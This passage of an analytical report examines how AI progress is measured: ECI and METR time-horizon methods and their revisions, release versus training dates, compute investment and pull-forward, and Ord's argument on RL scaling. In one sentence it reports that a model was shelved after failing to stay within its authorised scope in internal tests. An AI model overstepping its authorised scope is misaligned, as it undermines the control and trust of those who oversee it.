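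The distances between ECI scores depend on Epoch's assumption that every benchmark has the same logistic curve, apart from its position and steepness. A straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits about equally well, and Lewis expects the broad picture would hold if Epoch used another curve for every benchmark. The bigger concern is that benchmarks may not all share one shape. Each is informative over a limited range of ability, and the hard ones are mostly new. If the hard benchmarks' curves have a different shape, a gain near the top of the scale could add more points than an equal gain lower down.

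The time horizon is measured in minutes, which are a familiar unit but a strange scale for ability. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. Counted in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon avoids this absurd result. Lewis suspects that horizons grow exponentially partly because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

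Lewis also proposes that the 2024 speed-ups in the ECI and in METR's data have a common cause in the tests themselves. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time of the first reasoning models, which are good at those tasks. In his analysis of the ECI data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same difference in ability produces a larger difference in score. METR's suite has a similar change where a set of very short tasks gives way to longer ones. Models reached that point, at about 25% of tasks solved, around the time their scores began to climb faster. If Lewis is right, the two speed-ups are not independent evidence of faster progress, because the same distortion affected both measures.

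Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, which Epoch's method already allows for, or the older ones may only look shallow because most recent models score near the maximum on them. WeirdML showed no speed-up, which fits his account because it is a single, less steep benchmark, but also fits Epoch's explanation that developers had not trained for it.

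*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found a related distortion, a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, which METR's data can partly check. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, so progress would look fast while models' horizons cross it and slower afterwards. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling time of under four months. The kink can't explain such fast growth above 30 minutes. This doesn't refute Lewis, since he places the steeper tasks throughout the range above the seam.

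A forecaster can also reply that predicting when models will complete month-long tasks requires only a regular series of time horizons. If that series speeds up, the predicted date moves earlier, regardless of how the horizon relates to intelligence. Lewis objects that this postpones the problem, because someone still has to show that a month-long horizon means what the forecaster cares about. He is right, but his objection is about the milestone's importance and doesn't change its predicted date. "The ECI rose 1.85 times as fast" can therefore be true even if "AI became capable 1.85 times as fast" has no exact meaning.

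### Comparing dates instead of points

Measuring how many months one developer is behind another doesn't require a scale with equal intervals. Suppose one developer's models reach 50%, 73% and 88% in January, July and the following January, while a rival's reach the same scores in April, October and the following April. The rival is three months behind at every level. Converting the scores to odds or log-odds changes their values but not the dates they were reached. The same is true of any rescaling *f* that keeps the order, because a series *y* reaches the level L on the same day that *f*(*y*) reaches *f*(L).

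If the rival does not reach 88% until the following July, its lag has doubled to six months on every such scale. Either the leader has sped up relative to the rival or the rival has slowed down.

The lag between developers can't be used to detect an acceleration they all share. A gap of 5 ECI points is a lag of four months when developers gain 15 points a year, but if they all double their pace and the gap stays at 5 points, the lag falls to two months. Changing the tests can also affect the lag. For example, adding coding benchmarks to an index can move a developer that specialises in coding ahead of its rival.

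### When the instrument changes

METR's series shows how much a trend can move without any new models. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

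| Time horizon in minutes | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's new estimates widened the gap between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. Across all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which makes growth about a quarter faster. The two sets of models don't match exactly, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, but it attributed the new trend mainly to using tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models in that comparison.

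In early March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its horizon estimates. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer, then finding the length at which success is 50%. A penalty in the program had made these curves too flat, which METR found had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the pace METR had measured since 2024. Anyone who combined old values for earlier models with corrected values for newer ones would therefore have seen a false slowdown of up to about a month.

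By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged version as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has few tasks that long and none over 30 hours, so in that range the 50% point depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of tasks.

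Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results were better, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for occasional failures on easy tasks. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public lowered the original horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five research-engineering tasks. For most models, the same exclusion changes the horizon by only 5% to 10%.

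Such choices matter a great deal over a short stretch of the trend. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon's doubling time was eight weeks on the full suite. It rises to about 19 weeks if Opus 4.6 is scored on the private tasks alone and Opus 4.5 keeps its full-suite value.

Longer trends are less sensitive to errors in task length. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, all horizons change by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people's completion times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

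Errors that affect only the long tasks are harder to dismiss. METR acknowledges that if its time estimates for these tasks are systematically off, it may have misjudged the acceleration of 2025. If the estimates were twice as long as they should be, the newest models would appear to have gained one extra doubling. That would hardly change a trend measured over six or seven years and a dozen doublings. But in a single year with four apparent doublings, only three would be real, and the doubling time would be four months instead of three. The estimates could also be too short, which would understate growth. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had.

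METR changed how it measures time horizons again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Time horizons measured after the update shouldn't simply be added to the old trend line.

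### Training for the tested skills

Developers can also steepen a curve by concentrating on what the tests measure. They don't need to cheat to do this, since any task a computer can grade can also serve as training material, as METR points out. In *47*, a podcast episode recorded in September 2025, Filan raised METR's focus on software with METR researcher David Rein. Rein said developers concentrate on the same areas, and he called it a legitimate concern that METR's results therefore overestimate ability elsewhere. He also argued that if the training methods are general, companies could apply them to other work fairly easily.

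An index might give equal weight to coding and to everything else, with both improving by 10 points a year. Developers then shift their training towards coding, which starts to improve by 20 points a year while the rest continues at 10. The index now rises by 15 points a year. This speed-up is real, but it comes only from coding. If the people who run the index later add coding tests until they make up 80% of the weight, the index rises by 18 points a year. The increase from 15 to 18 comes entirely from the new weights, since the models are improving at the same rates as before.

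Some evidence suggests that models do worse on work that is harder to grade. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show where models are weak today, but METR would need scores from earlier models on the same tasks to show that judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

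Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is weak evidence about the trend because it covers only four months and compares measurements with forecasts. But real work is the right thing to measure, since nobody designed it to be gradable.

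### Which date belongs on the chart?

Most charts place a model at its release date, which is public and easy to check. The release date suits questions about what customers or criminals can use, but it also depends on commercial and safety decisions made after the model was finished.

The date training ended is better than the release date for judging whether research has sped up, because it is closer to when the model gained the ability. Companies rarely publish this date, and it can be vague, since they may keep adjusting a model until launch. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives only a month or a pair of months for the three unreleased Anthropic models in a METR report.

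Anyone studying whether AI helps build its successors needs the date each model was first used internally. A model can speed up its developer's research once staff start using it, which may be months before launch and even before training ends.

A score's publication date is a poor substitute for all three. METR added o3 to its page on the day OpenAI released it, but added GPT-5.2 eight weeks after its release. METR also skips some releases and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

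### How releases bend a frontier curve

If a developer improves steadily but releases once a year, the public frontier is six months out of date on average. If it switches to a release every two months, the average lag falls to one month. The public curve gains an extra five months of progress during the switch, even though the research has not sped up.

Counting records instead of points makes this problem much worse. Lewis gives the example of a company holding back one far stronger model. The company could launch it in a single step or as a hundred small upgrades, and the upgrades would look like an unprecedented burst of progress on a chart of rankings.

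Keeping only the record-setters adds a smaller distortion, because the best of several noisy scores usually overstates the model's ability. Suppose three equally able models come out in a quarter and each score has an independent error of about 2 points. On average, the best score is 1.7 points above their true ability, or 3.1 points above with ten models. If the field grows from three such models a quarter to ten, the measured frontier rises by 1.4 points without any model improving, which is equivalent to about five weeks of progress at 15 points a year.

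When companies withhold models, public releases alone can hide a speed-up or make it look like a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with one step up at Claude Mythos, but that adding its internal models points to a faster rate of progress.

A cancelled launch leaves the same kind of gap. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A chart by release date omits the model, although a chart by training date would place it in September at the latest, because OpenAI was already testing it then. If it had come out in October with an ECI score of, say, 170, it would have split the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 166 to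 Claude Fable 5.2's 174 into two steps, and the jump to Fable 5.2 would have looked smaller.

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, was suspended after its launch. It had already set its record, and a chart of records can't go down. A chart of what companies have been able to build should keep that point, but a chart of what the public can use should drop to the best model still available while the suspension lasts. If access resumes, the public-access chart will jump back up, and a reader who doesn't know why may mistake the jump for new progress.

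### An invented developer with shrinking delays

A hypothetical developer finishes training a model every three months, each 3 points better than the last, so its models improve by 12 points a year. At first it spends six months testing and preparing each model for launch, but it gradually shortens this to two months.

| Model | Training ends (month) | Score | Delay (months) | Release (month) | Public rate since previous release (points a year) |
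|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 6 | 6 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 103 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 106 | 5 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 109 | 4 | 13 | 18 |
| 5 | 12 | 112 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 | 15 | 115 | 2 | 17 | 18 |
| 7 | 18 | 118 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 8 | 21 | 121 | 2 | 23 | 12 |

From month 9 to month 17, the public sees progress speed up by 50%, to 18 points a year, even though the data contain no noise. A statistical test would correctly find a break in this series, but the same models lie on a straight line when plotted by the date their training ended.

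After month 17 the public rate returns to 12 points a year, but the curve stays 4 points above its old path, which puts it four months ahead. A one-time jump in the release calendar looked like a rate change for eight months. If the delay later returned to six months, the lead would disappear and the whole episode would be a timing shift.

When the delay changes by *r* months for each calendar month, the public rate is

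public rate = true rate × (1 − r)

In the example, the delay falls by four months over eight months, so *r* is −0.5 and the public rate is 12 × 1.5 = 18. This is the demographers' formula for postponed births. The formula failed for AI releases earlier in this report because a release has nothing equivalent to the mother's age. The time since training ended can fill that role, and dividing 18 by 1.5 recovers the true rate of 12. The correction removes only the effect of the release delay, so a real change in the pace of training would still show.

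Mixing release dates with training dates creates a worse illusion. Suppose an analyst in month 18 plots the first five models by release date, then uses leaked documents to add models 6 and 7 at the dates their training ended. Models 5 and 6 both fall on month 15, with scores of 112 and 115, so the line between them is vertical.

### Checks to run before reporting a change

1. Refit the index using only benchmarks published before the suspected break. Later tests can't have caused a bend that survives this. If the bend disappears, the result means less, because removing benchmarks also removes much of the data.
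2. Redraw the series in raw success rates and in log-odds. If the bend appears in only one of them, name the unit whenever reporting it. For a claim that one developer has pulled ahead, use the lag in months at several fixed scores.
3. Use one version of the test suite and one version of the statistics for the whole series. Where the suite has changed, run the same models on both versions and report how far the trend moves before any new model enters it.
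4. Look for the same bend in work that developers have not trained for, and drop the longest tasks, or any small group of tasks, to see whether the newest models depend on them.
5. Plot every model by release and again by the end of training, without mixing the two. A developer that used to wait six months can gain at most six months of lead by shortening its delays, so a longer lead needs another explanation.
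6. Add the strong models that didn't set records, as Epoch did in its April 2026 report, and count how many models were in contention in each period.
7. Enter each known but unreleased model twice, once with a low guess for its score and once with a high one. If the guesses lead to different verdicts, the public data can't settle the question yet.

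## Does early investment add to AI progress or only bring it forward?

A lead that survives those checks is real, but the developer may have gained it by using money or chips it had planned to use later. It will then have fewer resources for its next models, and the lead will shrink. This kind of pull-forward can start at any stage from a company's budget to its finished model, and delays between stages affect when it becomes visible.

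### From money to models

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Little of that spending can have improved a model yet.

Construction is the slowest step. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction until a data centre reaches one gigawatt of power capacity, enough to supply roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives about two years as typical. Epoch AI gets its construction dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Where it has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, so its data can't reliably show a delay of a month or two.

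Installing chips in a finished building takes much less time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip comes into use between six weeks and six months after its sale, though it says detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Sometimes a delay affects the whole industry at once. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 servers reportedly had to wait months to use them because the racks overheated.

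Training runs, the next step, have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI sees no economic sense in extending them much beyond nine months. Allowing some time for testing, a company that buys chips for an existing building can release a model trained on them in about a year, and a company that builds a new site can do so in about three. The spending surge of 2026 is therefore a poor explanation for a model released that spring.

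A laboratory can skip most of these steps by renting. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic's capacity jumped, but SpaceX's own AI laboratory lost the use of the same chips, so the deal itself added no capacity to the industry.

### Yearly spending and installed computing power

Spending is a flow, an amount per year, while installed computing power is a stock, the amount built up by a given date. OpenAI's capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, so it added 0.4 gigawatts in 2024 and about 1.3 in 2025. If it added half as much in 2026 as in 2025, its stock would still grow by about a third.

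Suppose a laboratory plans to buy 100 units of computing power a year, but buys the second year's chips in the first.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned purchases | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Actual purchases | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Planned stock | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Actual stock | 200 | 200 | 300 |

The laboratory's purchases boom and then collapse, but its stock stays flat for a year and ends up at the level the laboratory had always planned.

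The table overstates the benefit of buying early because it assumes that chips bought later are no better. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year since 2023. If the laboratory has a fixed sum to spend each year, spending each sum in its own year would give it 100 units in the first year and 149 in the second, for a total of 249. Spending both sums in the first year would give it 200, putting it ahead for a year and then 20% behind. The actual loss depends on the month in which it buys, since computing power per dollar barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

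Training compute is a flow too. A run uses part of a laboratory's stock of chips for some months, so the laboratory can train an unusually large model without buying more chips, by taking some away from experiments or customers. Raising the share used for the run from 20% to 60% triples the run's size. The laboratory can't triple the share again, because that would take more than 100% of its chips.

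### A 25-fold step followed by a standstill

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Imagine a laboratory that normally keeps this pace. One year it multiplies its training compute by 25, and the next year it repeats a run of the same size. The lead in compute, measured in years, is

lead = log(actual compute / planned compute) / log 5

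After the first year, this is log 5 / log 5, or one year. After the second, it is log 1 / log 5, or zero years.

The lead in ability is smaller. A fivefold increase in compute is worth about half a year of progress, according to the estimates by Ho and colleagues used earlier. On a trend of 14 ECI points a year, about 7 points would come from more compute and 7 from better methods and data.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
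|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Actual training compute | 1 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Lead in compute | 0 | 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| Planned gain in ECI points | 0 | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Actual gain in ECI points | 0 | 21 | 28 | 42 |
| Lead in ability | 0 | 6 months | 0 | 0 |

Scores still rise by 7 points in the second year because researchers keep improving their methods while compute stays flat. Anyone waiting for scores to stop rising would therefore miss the slowdown that offsets the earlier gains.

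### How part of the lead can last

In the example, nobody uses the early model. In practice, the laboratory can sell it, and its researchers can use it in their work.

Suppose extra sales revenue makes the second year's run one and a half times as large as planned, 37.5 instead of 25. Compute is then log 1.5 / log 5 years, or three months, ahead of plan, which is worth about 1.8 ECI points. Suppose also that the model helps researchers improve their methods 20% faster that year, so they gain 8.4 points instead of 7. The laboratory finishes the second year 3.2 points above its plan, a lead of almost three months. If it then returns to its normal growth, it keeps that lead, so a little under half of the original six months has become a one-time jump.

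Some evidence supports the revenue channel. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity in each year. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, argued that more computing power in those years would have brought in customers sooner. If she is right, capacity that arrives early helps to pay for the next expansion. But the ratio would also be steady if demand came first and OpenAI rented capacity to meet it, and Friar was defending her company's spending.

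An owner with more chips than it needs can also rent them out. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, and Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for other SpaceX chips starting in October 2026. SpaceX therefore earns money from building early, although part of the computing power now serves its competitors.

### How economists measure pull-forward

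In the summer of 2009, the US government paid car dealers $3,500 to $4,500 each time a customer traded in an old car with poor fuel economy for a more efficient new one. The programme cost $2.85 billion, according to NBER's *Cash for Clunkers Had Modest and Short-Lived Effects*. Car sales jumped, but national figures couldn't show how many of those sales the subsidy had caused, because the country was coming out of a recession at the same time.

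In *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, Mian and Sufi (2012) used differences between cities to get around this. They counted how many eligible old cars each city had in the summer of 2008, before the programme existed. Cities with few such cars could gain little from the subsidy, so their sales showed roughly what would have happened without it. From this comparison, they estimated that the programme added 370,000 sales in July and August 2009. Over the next ten months, new-car sales were lower in cities with many old cars than in the others, which offset most of the increase. In their 2010 working paper, they had put the increase at 360,000 and found it almost completely reversed by March 2010. They found no sign of an effect on employment.

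A second study, *Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra and Puller), compared households whose old cars just met the eligibility rules with households whose cars just missed them. Nearly 60% of the subsidies went to households that would have bought a car in those two months anyway. The others bought at most eight months early. The fuel rules also steered buyers to vehicles that cost $5,000 less on average, so total spending on new cars fell over the ten months.

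Business investment also responds to deadlines. A 2002 US tax law let firms deduct 30% of the cost of certain equipment immediately and the other 70% on the usual schedule. A firm that bought a $100 machine still deducted $100 in total, but it deducted part of that sooner. In *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, House and Shapiro (2008) compared types of equipment that benefited a lot from this law and a similar one in 2003 with types that benefited little. Investment in the types that benefited most rose sharply. They estimated a supply elasticity between 6 and 14, which means that suppliers provide 6% to 14% more equipment when the price rises by 1%.

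House and Shapiro explain that long-lived equipment gives almost the same service over its life whether a firm buys it this year or next, so even a small temporary saving is reason enough to change when it buys. The elasticity is less certain than the rise in investment, because it depends on equipment prices rising by the full value of the subsidy, which they could not see in the price data. The subsidy raised output across the whole economy by only perhaps 0.1% to 0.2%.

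### Deadlines for buying chips

The argument about long-lived equipment fits data-centre buildings and power lines better than chips. At the recent rate of improvement, waiting a year cuts the price of the same computing power by about a third. If a company had no use for the chips in the meantime, a tariff due next year would have to reach 49% before buying early paid off. An export ban is a much stronger reason to buy early, since the buyer may never get another chance. The US tax law of July 2025 is a weaker reason, because it restored the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment with no expiry date.

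To show that a tariff or ban pulled orders forward, one would need to compare buyers who faced the deadline with similar buyers who did not, as with the cars, and find a shortfall in the exposed buyers' orders afterwards. High orders before the deadline would not be enough. Mian and Sufi could compare 957 cities. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power cover only five AI developers, and those developers watch one another's plans. The estimates are also mostly for the end of each year, so an eight-month shift could fall entirely between two of them.

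Epoch AI considers it possible that customers temporarily buy chips they can't yet install in order to secure future supply. It adds that they can't keep this up for long without wasting money, so persistent bottlenecks would eventually reduce chip sales.

OpenAI's building programme is a clearer case of a plan running early. In January 2025 the company committed to securing 10 gigawatts of US capacity by the end of the decade, and just over a year later it said it had passed that mark, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem*. It was using far less than that at the end of 2025, about 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI is also evaluating sites beyond the original target, which suggests a larger plan more than an old one carried out early, unless the later sites come slowly or not at all.

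### What the record of training compute shows

In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, with a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI counted the calculations in each published design where it could. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed the chips ran at about a third of full speed. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for such a large increase.

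OpenAI's measurements were sound, but the growth rate did not last. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ calculations in 2017. Extending OpenAI's trend line from there gives roughly 2.6 × 10³¹ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly one fifty-thousandth as many.

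AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its time. A line drawn back from Grok 4 at 4.4-fold or fivefold a year puts AlphaGo Zero between two and three years ahead of schedule. That lead later disappeared, so for the size of the largest runs it was a timing shift. (Grok 4 was itself a very large run, so the true lead may have been greater.)

According to OpenAI's account, growth had been so fast because projects went from using a few chips to using many. Until 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight chips, and by 2016 the large projects used 10 to 100. Better methods for splitting work across chips then allowed many more. Going from one chip to a hundred is cheap, and even the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth only a few million dollars, but each further hundredfold step costs a hundred times as much as the one before.

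Some of today's growth also comes from sources that will run out. Longer training runs contribute a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Without that factor, fivefold annual growth becomes about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. Chip supply is growing more slowly than either rate. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

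Leading laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the total supply of AI chips if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI chips now amount to about 20 million H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so there is room for leading laboratories to keep increasing their share for several more years. Epoch AI thinks that scaling beyond that point would require an economic transformation.

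### When a smaller run hides growing investment

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, so OpenAI's compute seemed to fall on a chart of final training runs. Before GPT-5, each numbered generation of GPT had used about a hundred times more compute than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern would have taken a training run of 10²⁷ calculations.

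Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final runs, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, which shapes the model afterwards. With the new reasoning methods, a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what had previously cost $202 million.

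OpenAI could have applied its post-training methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but with rivals close behind, it lacked the time and data for this and the experiments it would have required. Epoch AI expected post-training to keep growing at its recent pace for not much more than a year, after which developers would return to larger training runs. On this account, GPT-5 shows a timing shift in training compute but not in ability, which kept rising on trend. Later models would make up the delay in compute.

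### Spending in 2026

In January, the four companies' forecasts for 2026 capital spending totaled at least $640 billion. By October, the total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, a range that EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also reports. Meta had raised the low end of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so its cut appears to be only a delay in spending.

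The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so the forecasts leave about $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter. That is close to the third quarter's figure, which was 22% higher than the second's. The stock of computing power would still be rising as fast as in the record third quarter, although journalists may well report in January that AI investment has stopped growing.

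The dollar figures are also roughly consistent with the chip data. If spending grows by 84% in a year and each dollar buys 49% more computing power, purchases grow by a factor of 2.7, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.5. The match is only approximate because much of the money goes into buildings and equipment other than AI chips.

### Ord's case that some scaling can't be repeated

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that gains from reinforcement learning (RL) had required little compute only because developers started with so little RL. He began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show how scores on a mathematics competition changed with the compute used for RL training and with the compute used to answer questions, called inference. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%,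 while a hundred times more RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since each tenfold increase in RL raised the score about half as much, RL would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the effect of 100-fold more inference.

OpenAI could make increases like that because RL used such a small share of training compute. The next table follows Ord's arithmetic, with pre-training compute set at 1.

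| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase for the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The increase in each row improves the model by about the same amount, but later increases cost more. Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply those total costs by about a million. He estimated that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

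A gain that can't be repeated can still raise AI ability permanently. A laboratory that has learned to train reasoning models can use the method on every later model. If Ord is right, the fast progress since 2024 will eventually look like a large one-time jump followed by a slower rate, but his argument doesn't imply that the frontier will return to its earlier trend.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models work through longer answers, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes come from only a few points. Training methods also improve. In one comparison, performance rose more than twice as much per tenfold increase in RL training with a newer method as with an older one, although at a far smaller scale than o1. If the slope in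 Ord's chart doubled, a 100-fold increase in RL would achieve what he thought required a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord worries that users must pay for long answers every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI also replies that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (pieces of text) in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI concedes that small, cheap models do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle. Falling prices also help less with the next abilities, where Ord expects the problem to arise, than with existing ones.

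In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought RL could grow another tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November 2026 therefore doesn't contradict him, though he had expected a slight slowdown this year and the ECI shows none. He added that benchmarks that ignore cost might barely show the problem, because developers can keep raising scores by spending more on inference. A fair test would track the best score available at a fixed price per task.

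An earlier forecast of this kind may have been premature. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that limits on land, energy and construction time would slow the growth in the size of training runs. AI capabilities have kept improving at the same pace as before since GPT-5, but developers disclose too little about their training runs to show whether growth in their size has slowed.

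### How to recognise repayment

Mian and Sufi's method of adding up the extra sales and then subtracting the later shortfall also works for chips. An analyst would set the expected path of purchases in advance and keep a running total of actual purchases minus expected ones. The total returns to zero if the early purchases were only brought forward, and stays positive if they were additional.

Fast growth makes the later shortfall in purchases hard to see. Suppose planned chip sales are 100 units this quarter and, at 2.5-fold annual growth, 250 units in the same quarter next year. If buyers make 30 of those 250 purchases now instead, sales are 30% above plan this quarter and 12% below plan a year later. Sales still rise from 130 to 220 units, so an analyst who looks only for falling sales would miss the shortfall.

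Capital spending in 2027 will give an early indication of whether investment in 2026 was additional or only brought forward. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. Spending near that level would be hard to reconcile with the idea that they had already used their 2027 budgets in 2026. Under the same estimate, the companies would pay out about $163 billion more than they take in, and they had already issued large amounts of debt. If lenders become less willing to fund them, spending cuts could come in 2028 or later.

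If early investment only brings progress forward, the slowdown that follows would appear in chip deliveries and the size of the next training run before it appeared in test scores. In the 25-fold example, the frontier gains 7 points in the second year, half its usual rate. The waiting times calculated earlier imply that a change of about that size takes some 15 months to recognise from quarterly records, so the slow year would be over before the scores could confirm it. Chip deliveries and the size of the next run would also help to distinguish this slowdown from a pause in training, because chips can keep arriving while a laboratory holds back its runs.

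## Did Anthropic's models jump once, or start improving faster?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models made about six months of progress in those two months, as measured by the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. In November, METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mythos was announced midway through the year METR measured, so a single large jump at that point would raise the average rate of improvement for the whole year.

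### What Mythos changed

Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the public ECI, close to the industry-wide trend. Todd suspected the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's contains more programming and more long, independent tasks. A reader commenting on his article offered a simpler explanation. The public estimate was Naam's conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so both charts used the same data and differed only in which models Mythos was compared with.

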